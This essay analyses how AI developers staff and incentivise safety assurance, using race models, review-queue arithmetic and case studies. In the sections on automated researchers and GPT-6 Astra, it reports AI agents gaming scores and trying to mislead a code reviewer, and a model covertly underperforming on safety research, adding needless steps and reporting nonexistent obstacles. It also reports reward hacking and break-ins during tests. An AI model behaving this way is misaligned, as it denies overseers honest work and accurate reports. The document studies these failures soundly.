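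Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level. Against this, the team has a 1/n chance of having won anyway, and in that case has made disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

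safety level = μ/(en),

or at full safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), both choose full safety.

These results depend on the assumptions that the winner takes everything and that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Even within the model, adding teams does not always increase the danger. When each team knows its own capability but not the others', only the weaker teams take risks, and if capability matters enough, adding teams makes a weaker team less likely to win.

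*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the race for a prize from the sharing of harm, using a model of three companies that divide their computing power, rather than their staff, between research, safety and customers. A catastrophe at any one company destroys the prospects of all three, so each counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, as in the s = 1/3 example. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Companies that race get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

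In Gan's main case, the contest for the prize explains about 65% of the gap between those two probabilities, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the causes. When he assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, it explains 44%. But he assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and set the strength of the contest to match, rather than measuring it. He describes his numbers as a scenario, not estimates.

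The model also suggests that a larger safety share may not be enough by itself. Raising safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power at all three companies lowers the racing companies' risk only from 75% to 53.6%, because Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing power it receives. Five times the safety computing power therefore produces only about 1.6 times the learning. If additional assurance work increased learning more than Gan assumes, the safety share would matter more relative to speed.

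Companies can also hold back because a disaster would hurt them too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading company gets ahead of that knowledge, and it would end both companies' profits. The paper compares racing with pacing, in which a leader far enough ahead waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels either pattern can persist, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. These results assume that the companies consider only their own lost profits. Restraint would be easier to sustain if they also counted losses to society.

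*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related objection. It rejects the idea that a race is a prisoner's dilemma, as it is often described, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. One reason is that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. Some company leaders also talk as if their choice depends on their rivals. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that if companies have too little confidence that their rivals would ever stop, every equilibrium of its model ends in disaster.

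Experimental evidence is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people raced in pairs. In each round a player advanced either one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and each unsafe choice made a setback more likely if the player won or tied. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, contrary to the preregistered prediction. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafely after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but the statistical support was borderline and depended on which other factors the analysis included. Because every pair competed, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of competition. The setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

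### What a company gains from its own assurance

Competition can also push spending on safety up. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. For example, if a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency that prevents such accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. Because part of each agency's gain comes from its competitors, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. That is too much for their shareholders as a group, but not necessarily for their customers.

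In the main version of the model, the provider, which corresponds to a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, bears no accident costs and benefits from safety only through the fees the agencies pay. Those fees don't give it the full value of its safety work, so it may invest too little. Tsoy covers ordinary errors but not catastrophes. He also assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful, which removes one reason a company might do less of it.

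Armstrong and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Tsoy mainly because they differ on what a developer must do to win. Testing only slows a developer down in a race to be first, but it wins customers in a market where buyers suffer from a model's faults and can tell which products have fewer. A developer may face both pressures at once, and spend heavily on preventing wrong answers and outages but little on dangers its customers never see.

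Breaches and accidents can also hurt the developer directly. OpenAI, for example, paused training after the Hugging Face break-in. The public reaction could do more damage than such a pause. A participant in the expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected developers to want to avoid an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. But the backlash would also hurt careful companies, so each developer would bear only part of the damage its accident did to the industry, which again makes s less than 1. The same participant suggested that developers could form a mutual insurance company and police one another through it.

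### When more assurance staff add little

Even a company that bore all the harm could hire too many assurance staff. With v = 9 and k = 3, the best share is 25%. Choosing 40% would lose as much value as keeping the best division but losing about 5% of the workforce, while choosing 10% would be like losing about 9%. The losses from overstaffing assurance include useful products that arrive late or not at all.

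Assurance staff can also be busy without preventing much harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies to them as well as to product engineers. If an evaluator's promotion depends on the number of reports completed, the evaluator has a reason to write another routine report instead of spending a month on one strange result. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating. An assurance team could likewise improve a model's test scores without making the model safer.

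A company may also hire assurance staff partly for show. A well-known safety team can reassure customers, regulators and job applicants even if managers ignore its findings. The company then has a reason to hire people whose work is easy to publicise, and less reason to hire people for less visible work, such as removing old accounts from its servers. The incentives make this possible, but they are not evidence that any particular developer has done it.

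Assurance work that changes no decision lowers k in the allocation formula, because doubling the staff who do it prevents little extra harm. If k fell from 3 to 1, the best share of staff in assurance would be 10% even for a company that bore all the harm. A company with 10% of its staff in assurance might therefore be neglecting harm to others, or it might have about as many assurance staff as it can use while managers ignore most of what they find. Hiring more assurance staff would help in the first case. In the second, the company would first have to act on more of their findings, which would raise k enough to justify more hiring.

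## How much assurance work does development create, and can AI do it?

A company's need for assurance staff depends on how much there is to check, which grows with how much its developers produce. The number of developers is a poor guide, because the same team can produce several times as much once AI writes most of its code. AI can also do some of the checking, so its effect on the need for assurance staff depends on whether it speeds up production or checking more.

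### A queue of training environments

Suppose 40 developers make 200 training environments a week. An automated screen flags 10% of them, or 20, as possibly faulty, and a person has to decide whether each one is. Five reviewers each decide four cases a week, so the backlog stays the same size.

Then new tools let the same 40 developers make 600 environments a week. The screen now flags 60 of them, but the reviewers still clear only 20, so the queue grows by 40 a week and reaches 400 after ten weeks. At that point, a newly flagged environment will wait about 20 weeks for review. The backlog doesn't show up in the company's head count, which is still 40 developers and five reviewers.

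Each week the queue grows by

d × e × f − r × c,

where d is the number of developers, e the environments each one makes, f the share that the screen flags, r the number of reviewers and c the cases each reviewer clears. The queue holds steady when r/d = ef/c. At the start this is 5 × 0.1/4, or one reviewer for every eight developers. When output triples, it becomes three for every eight, so the company needs 15 reviewers.

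It could keep five reviewers and ask each to clear 12 cases a week, but in a 40-hour week that cuts the time for each case from ten hours to three hours and 20 minutes. It could also have developers test their environments more carefully before submitting them, and five reviewers would again be enough if the screen then flagged only 3.3%. Making the screen less sensitive to reach the same rate would shorten the queue just as much, but it would leave the faults in place.

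The harm a queue does depends on whether flagged environments stay in training while they wait. If they are kept out until someone clears them, a long queue slows capability work, which gives managers a reason to hire reviewers. If they stay in, the product loses nothing in the short run, but the model learns from the faults. If half the flags are correct, 200 faulty environments would be in use after ten weeks.

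Faults that the screen misses never reach the review queue. If they affect 1% of environments, two faulty environments a week go undetected at first, and six a week after output triples, however quickly the reviewers work.

### Anthropic's month-long freeze

Anthropic had this problem in the spring of 2026. Since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking it noticed only late in training, it had been building tools to detect bad habits that models learn in reinforcement learning. Over several generations of models, these tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment. By that spring, Anthropic acknowledges, it was producing environments faster than these systems could vet them. Faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them.

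The company also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. While tracing the error to several misconfigurations, the company found other problems in code that had accumulated over time. The queue formula leaves out this kind of work, since old code can need checking even in a week when nobody adds anything new.

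These problems led to the month-long freeze on environment changes in April. The quality and monitoring teams used it to rebuild the underlying software while environment owners tested and repaired their own environments. During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Every repaired environment had to pass a new certification before it could be used in another training run.

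The example helps explain why the owners' help mattered. If production stops and the five reviewers work alone, they need 20 weeks to clear 400 cases. If the 40 developers also clear four cases a week each, the queue is gone in a little over two weeks. But once the developers go back to making 600 environments a week, the queue grows by 40 cases a week again unless fewer environments are faulty or each takes less time to check. Anthropic also made changes that could outlast the freeze, including a specification that all environments must now meet and a completely rebuilt review process.

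Anthropic does not disclose how many environments or reviewers it had, so outsiders can't calculate how far its checking had fallen behind. It also doesn't explain why human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings. The reviewers may have been rushed, or the monitors may have raised so many false alarms that reviewers stopped trusting them. Adding reviewers would help if they were rushed, but only better monitors would reduce the false alarms. The company says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning and working to make its detection more precise.

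Anthropic's security staff similarly concluded in early April that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because employees were using so many AI agents. Anthropic temporarily moved engineers from other work to help, but it overlooked evaluations in that effort, especially those run by outside partners. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. Claude's break-ins during outside tests, which Anthropic disclosed in July, happened in these less closely monitored evaluations.

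### Staffing rules from software

Software companies often decide how many testers to employ by setting a ratio, such as one tester for every four developers. A ratio is easy to budget for, but it fits only one combination of output, fault rate and checking speed. Two companies might have the same ratio, with 40 developers and ten testers each. Developers at the first each make two changes a week and test them before handing them over, while developers at the second each make ten and test none. The second company's testers receive five times as many changes, with more faults in each.

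Like the assurance share, a ratio depends on whom a company counts. Another company's ratio is therefore weak evidence of what a company needs, and even the company's own ratio from last year may be out of date.

An error budget limits how much failure a team may cause before it has to change what it is doing, without fixing the number of staff in advance. For example, a service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A 30-minute outage leaves 13 minutes. A team that uses up the budget stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service meets its target again.

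A company can also cap the time a team spends on operations, meaning alerts, repairs and other routine work. With a 50% cap, a team of ten can spend at most five people's time on operations, and the rest goes to improvements that reduce future work. If operations grow to need seven people, the developers who built the service take back the extra two people's work. They then have less time to add features, so operations work grows more slowly.

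An AI developer could apply the same idea to training environments by letting, say, 2% of a team's environments fail inspection. A team with 100 environments could have two failures, but after a third failure it would have to make repairs before adding more. This works for faults that are common enough to count and mild enough to tolerate, but it would not work for the theft of model weights. With a 5% chance of theft each year, the company would still have about a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one, and its unspent budget would look like proof of good security.

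### When AI writes the code

The most detailed evidence on how checking changes when output rises comes from a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests that each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the records but took no part in the analysis.

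The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI. To account for company-wide trends, they also compared these developers with colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that, by April 2026, AI had raised a developer's output by 46%. Actual output per active developer had risen more, to slightly over double, because it also reflected changes that affected everyone.

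| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. These figures imply that the number of active developers also grew about 1.5 times, so a manager tracking the ratio of reviewers to developers would have seen almost no change despite the heavier load.

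The percentages also understate the growth in code merged without human review, because the total number of pull requests has risen. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, the company now has about 310. People review about 211 of these, up from 89, and the number that no person reviews has grown about ninefold, from 11 to 99.

It is less clear whether this made the software worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after merging AI-written code. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or for new ones in AI-written code. Their measures would also miss outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. They conclude only that quality did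 not suddenly drop.

Even if the fault rate stays constant, a company that makes more changes leaves its users and the staff who respond to failures with more faults to deal with. If 1% of changes contain a serious fault, a company that makes 1,000 changes a month gets ten such faults, and one that makes 3,100 gets 31.

After adjusting for the size of the change, He and colleagues found that AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites a larger analysis, of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds. These figures cover only code that someone reviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did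 not own the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

He and colleagues studied one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and they regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry. The company was not training frontier models. An AI developer has more reason to pay for human review, because a missed fault in the code that confines an AI agent can do more harm than one in business software. But if its agents write even more of its code, it will also have more code to review.

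### How fast the models change

AI developers have to test their models as well as their code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and reported that the company's models now improve about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times.

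According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI but considers that figure very uncertain. Staff still direct the research and use AI mostly as an assistant. In informal polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because an individual's speed-up isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

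Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the removals by arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

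Faster progress shortens the time available for testing. Suppose an advance in capability requires 300 person-weeks of evaluation. Six evaluators can do the work if the advance takes a year, but if it takes six months, the company needs 12, or tools that make each evaluator twice as fast. The effect could be larger or smaller in practice, because the index METR used mostly covers tasks with easily checked answers, and a model can score higher on those without becoming more dangerous.

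### AI agents as safety researchers

AI can also do assurance work, and some of the strongest evidence comes from an experiment in training models to behave better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Chen and Kirchner worked at Anthropic.

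Five agents worked on one behaviour at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model, using a single chip for about 30 minutes. It then shared the results with the other four agents and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions for training.

To score a method on each benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

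share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of their results. With results of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.4, so an agent could not do well by improving results on some benchmarks and neglecting another. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

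For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and did so after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

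Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents, unlike the people, could revise their methods after seeing the results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. A human team that could test 150 ideas might have done much better, though it would have cost far more.

An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. The $960 excludes the chips used for training and the time people spent choosing and validating the benchmarks. People using such agents may therefore shift from inventing methods to deciding what to measure.

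The agents also create checking work. They produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them. A monitor found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other cases included imitating a benchmark's format and trying to mislead the reviewer that approved the agents' code. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these cases, but the 2.4% includes only detected cheating. The reviewer and the monitor ran on the same Claude model as the agents, and might share their blind spots.

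In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This suggests that agents could take over a useful part of the work on production models. But neither score covers problems outside the ten behaviours, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains lasted after extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

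Their agents also had clear scores to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of judgements that are hard to supervise, such as whether the evidence shows that a model is safe. Agents could do this work honestly and still make systematic errors that neither they nor the people checking them notice. The company would then release an unsafe model with more confidence than if it had done no research. Cheap agents do not remove this danger, and a large volume of convincing reports could make it worse.

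### Agents that do less for safety

An AI agent may not be equally useful for capability research and assurance. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra adding unnecessary steps to safety projects, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One researcher's project on measuring sabotage by models made no progress for days until the researcher switched models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a news report in Chinese, describes how OpenAI investigated.

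The investigators wrote pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like capability research. They scored each model's work against a list of requirements that the model could not see. Astra met about 10% of the requirements when the task looked like safety research and 16% when it looked like capability research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

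Open refusals explained little of the gap, as OpenAI found by removing groups of results one after another.

| Results still included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated an intention to hold back secretly | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. The company found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, but it could not rule out motives that never appeared in the model's written reasoning. The link with ethical doubt fits the caution explanation but does not prove it, because the runs that showed doubt may have differed in other ways.

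The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. One automated scorer tended to give higher scores to secretly reduced effort than to an open refusal or a completed task, although OpenAI couldn't establish that this had caused the problem. If it did, this flaw in training made the model worse at helping people to find faults.

On these results, a company that split Astra's time equally between capability research and assurance would get only about five-eighths as much done on assurance as on capability research. The exact fraction may not hold elsewhere, since Astra met few of the requirements for either kind of work, and OpenAI designed the tasks used to test its own model. In everyday use by employees, Astra rarely said explicitly that it had decided to hold back in secret. It did so in 0.25% of safety and alignment tasks and 0.11% of ordinary capability tasks.

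The more serious problem is that Astra often gave no sign that it was doing less. In most of the sessions that first worried researchers, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. A researcher might conclude that a safeguard could not work when the agent had not tried hard enough to build it. The newer GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to OpenAI documentation that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

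### How many people does automated checking need?

If AI multiplies output by p and the number of cases each reviewer can clear by q, the number of reviewers a company needs is multiplied by p/q. If output triples and checking gets no faster, the company in the queue example needs 15 reviewers. It needs eight if checking becomes twice as fast, and still needs five if checking becomes three times as fast. The calculation assumes that faster reviewers remain as accurate and that AI-made environments are faulty as often as the old ones.

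An AI reviewer that is less accurate than human reviewers can still catch more faults, because it can read every change. Suppose 100 changes are faulty. Human reviewers who have time to read a third of them and spot 90% of the faults in those will catch 30. An AI reviewer that reads them all and spots 60% will catch 60. But if the same model wrote the changes, the 40 it misses may contain the kinds of mistake it makes most often, and a second copy of the model is unlikely to find them.

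Automated checking also needs computing power, which grows with the amount of activity it covers. If OpenAI's models did three times as much, its monitoring bill would roughly triple even if the company hired nobody. OpenAI first required this monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. In August 2026, once it suspected that Astra had critical cyber abilities, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. Monitoring can therefore cost more because a model has become more dangerous, even if people use it no more.

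People can check an automated reviewer by inspecting a random sample of what it approved. If they find no faults in a sample of n, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below 1% requires about 300 environments with no faults. The sample need not grow much with output, so the same reviewers could check the system whether it approves 500 or 5,000 environments a week.

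At four inspections each a week, the five reviewers would need 15 weeks to finish 300 and would have no time for flagged cases. If in that time the company changed the automated reviewer or the way it made environments, the earlier inspections might no longer apply. Even a fault rate just under 1% would let about five faulty environments into training for every 500 approved.

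## Which work is neglected when staff specialise?

The five reviewers in the queue example only review training environments. Practice makes them faster and better at it, but other people have to set up the machines that run the environments and check what those machines can connect to. Each of those people may assume that someone else does the checking. A company has a coverage gap when nobody is responsible for a task that safety depends on, or nobody has time to do it.

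### What specialisation gains and costs

Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, asked what stops people from specialising more narrowly. In their model, a team of identical people divides a range of tasks equally, and its output is limited by its weakest task. In a larger team, each person has fewer tasks and can spend longer learning each one, so output per person rises with team size. A doctor who specialises in surgery, for example, is more productive at it than one who operates occasionally, and has more reason to study it.

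Coordination also becomes more expensive as n grows. Each member gets a smaller share of what the team earns and so has more reason to slack off. More people can hold up the rest, and misunderstandings become more likely. Output per person after these costs is

y = B(n) − C(n),

where B is what each person produces and C is each person's share of the coordination costs. The team is the right size when one more specialist would add equally to both.

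Let B = 12√n and C = 2n, so that each person in a team of n produces B − C. Someone working alone produces 12 − 2 = 10. Output per person peaks at 36 − 18 = 18 in a team of nine, and falls to 48 − 32 = 16 in a team of 16. If new knowledge raises B by a third, to 16√n, the best team has 16 people, each covering a sixteenth of the work instead of a ninth. Becker and Murphy argue that growing knowledge does have this effect. Probably no more than 15% of physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with over 75% of American physicians by the time they wrote.

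Diagnosing strange test results can be neglected when staff specialise, because staff often don't know at first which specialist is needed. The fault may be in the model, the scoring rule or the network settings, and three narrow specialists might each examine their own part and find nothing wrong.

Becker and Murphy assume that teams divide the work efficiently, so every task in their model has someone to do it. If nobody did one of the tasks, output would fall to zero and the team would notice at once. Safety tasks are different because the product still works without them. A company can leave a test machine unchecked for months and see no effect on what it sells.

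### Tasks that don't lead to promotion

A task can also go undone when several people could easily do it. Babcock, Recalde and colleagues studied work that helps an organisation but does little for the career of the person who does it (*Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*). They first looked at a large public university that had emailed 3,271 academics asking for volunteers for faculty senate committees. Of these, 3.7% volunteered, 4.3% declined and 92% ignored the email.

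The researchers then reproduced the problem in a laboratory with 150 students in groups of three. Each group had two minutes to find a volunteer. If nobody volunteered, everyone received $1. If someone did, that person received $1.25 and the other two received $2 each. Everyone therefore wanted a volunteer but preferred it to be someone else.

In theory, adding possible volunteers can make it less likely that anyone steps forward. A person alone would always do the task, because $1.25 is more than $1. Suppose instead that there are two people, each of whom volunteers at the last second with probability p. Volunteering gains a person $0.25 if the other holds back. If both volunteer, the computer picks one at random, so volunteering costs an average of $0.375 compared with letting the other do it. The gain and the loss balance when

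0.25(1 − p) = 0.375p,

which gives p = 0.4. At least one of the two then volunteers 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. With three people, each volunteers 23.2% of the time, and the group finds a volunteer only about 54% of the time.

The students did better than this, finding a volunteer in 84.2% of rounds. But two-thirds of the volunteers waited until the last two seconds, and the share of rounds with a volunteer fell from 88.4% in the first five rounds to 80% in the last five.

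In a separate experiment with 80 students, a fourth person saw photographs of the group and asked one member to volunteer. The request was not binding, but 93.5% of groups now found a volunteer. People volunteered 65.5% of the time when asked and 14% of the time when not. The photographs may also have made a difference, since the students in the first experiment were anonymous. Still, the results suggest that a manager can get many neglected tasks done by asking a particular person, without making the tasks more rewarding.

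Relying on volunteers also distributes the work unevenly. At the university, 7.0% of women volunteered, compared with 2.6% of men. In the first laboratory experiment, women volunteered on average 3.4 times in ten rounds and men 2.3 times. The difference disappeared when everyone in the room was the same sex, which suggests that it came from what people expected of one another rather than from a fixed preference. When the fourth person could ask either a man or a woman, each woman had a 39% chance of being asked and each man 27%. A company that depends on volunteers for routine checks may therefore have no visible gap until the few people who do them leave or stop volunteering.

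These experiments made volunteering costly by design, so they can't show which jobs at an AI developer hold people back.

### Data work and model work

The best-known evidence from the AI industry dates from 2021. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for uses such as cancer diagnosis, road safety and wildlife protection. Twenty-three worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The title is a quote from one of them, who worked on healthcare in India.

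Interviewees said that building models led to publications, prestige and better jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and seldom rewarded. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of employees with several tasks, people put their effort into the work that was rewarded. The researchers looked for "data cascades", in which a problem with the data causes a growing series of problems later. For example, developers trained models to detect eye disease on clean images, and the models failed in clinics when the images had specks of dust on them. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% two or more. Some cascades took two or three years to appear, by which time the person who had hurried the data collection might have moved on.

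The interviews provide weaker evidence about status than the title suggests. Sambasivan and colleagues traced the cascades to four causes, and some people reported more than one. The most common was contact with a messy physical world, such as a traffic camera that moved in the wind (54.7% of interviewees), followed by too little knowledge of the field where the system would be used (43.4%). Conflicting rewards affected 32.1%, but only two of the 16 people in the American group. Poor documentation affected 20.8%. The researchers regard the low standing of data work as a condition behind all four causes, but many interviewees also described tight deadlines, clients who wouldn't pay for good data, and university courses that used only clean datasets. The study had no comparison group of people whose data work was well rewarded.

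The ranking may also have changed since 2020. In early 2026, Anthropic was advertising for an entire team to build training environments, which play much the same role in reinforcement learning as datasets did for older models. But building environments and checking them are separate jobs, and that spring the checking fell behind the building.

### Which safety topics AI companies publish on

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examines specialisation within safety research. It covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each to a single topic.

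| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking, honesty, unlearning and safety by design, combined | 10 |
| Model organisms (models that deliberately show bad behaviour, for study) | 1 |
| Safe interaction between AI systems | 0 |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 |

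Delaney and colleagues attribute some of the pattern to what companies gain from each kind of research. Human feedback makes a chatbot more useful to customers as well as safer. Customers hardly notice progress in interpretability, but it impresses technical job applicants. They also suggest that interpretability's share of papers may reflect the values and history of Anthropic, which published most of the interpretability papers. They expect companies to have little reason to take up model organisms, safe interaction between AI systems or safety by design.

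The map is now out of date, and at least one of these expectations has held up poorly. In 2026 Anthropic deliberately trained a model on flawed environments, producing an expensive model organism. Finke's analysis of company publications includes later work, but it separates safety from capability research without showing which safety topics receive attention.

Delaney and colleagues left out research on systems already in use and on preventing the theft of models. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) included research on systems in use in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. A language model classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses. They divided the credit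 for each paper among its authors' institutions to avoid counting joint papers twice.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addictive features and reward hacking | 6 | 16 |
| All generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |

Only 4% of company papers covered any of the risky areas in the full list, compared with 6% of university papers. But just 16% of company papers dealt with safety or reliability at all, so the 4% is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems. The differences between subjects are more informative. Universities published about 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but the ratio was about six to one for both medicine and misinformation. It was nearly one to one for hallucinations and coding errors, which paying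 customers notice quickly.

Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection. Companies do employ people to build filters and classifiers and to respond when someone defeats them, but publishing the details could help attackers, and a company's logs may contain evidence that someone could use against it in court. The small number of papers therefore doesn't show that few people do this work, but those who do it have fewer publications to show for it than people who study interpretability.

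Strauss and colleagues also describe a gap between developers and the outside businesses that build products on their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets the businesses' software use the model directly. These products may lack the protections in the developer's own app, and the outside business becomes responsible for adding them. They found little or no published research on how many businesses do so or how well their protections work. They say that Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations was used to examine use of the company's own app but not use through the API.

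### Does assurance have a ranking of its own?

If work on models carries more prestige than work on data, then within assurance, research may also carry more prestige than checking. A researcher who shows how a model represents deception can publish the result, present it at conferences and mention it in job applications. An engineer who finds an open internet connection on a contractor's test machine will probably just close it and move on. Removing old access rights and reading contractors' configuration files are equally hard to publicise. This is a hypothesis, since none of the studies above compares the standing of different assurance jobs.

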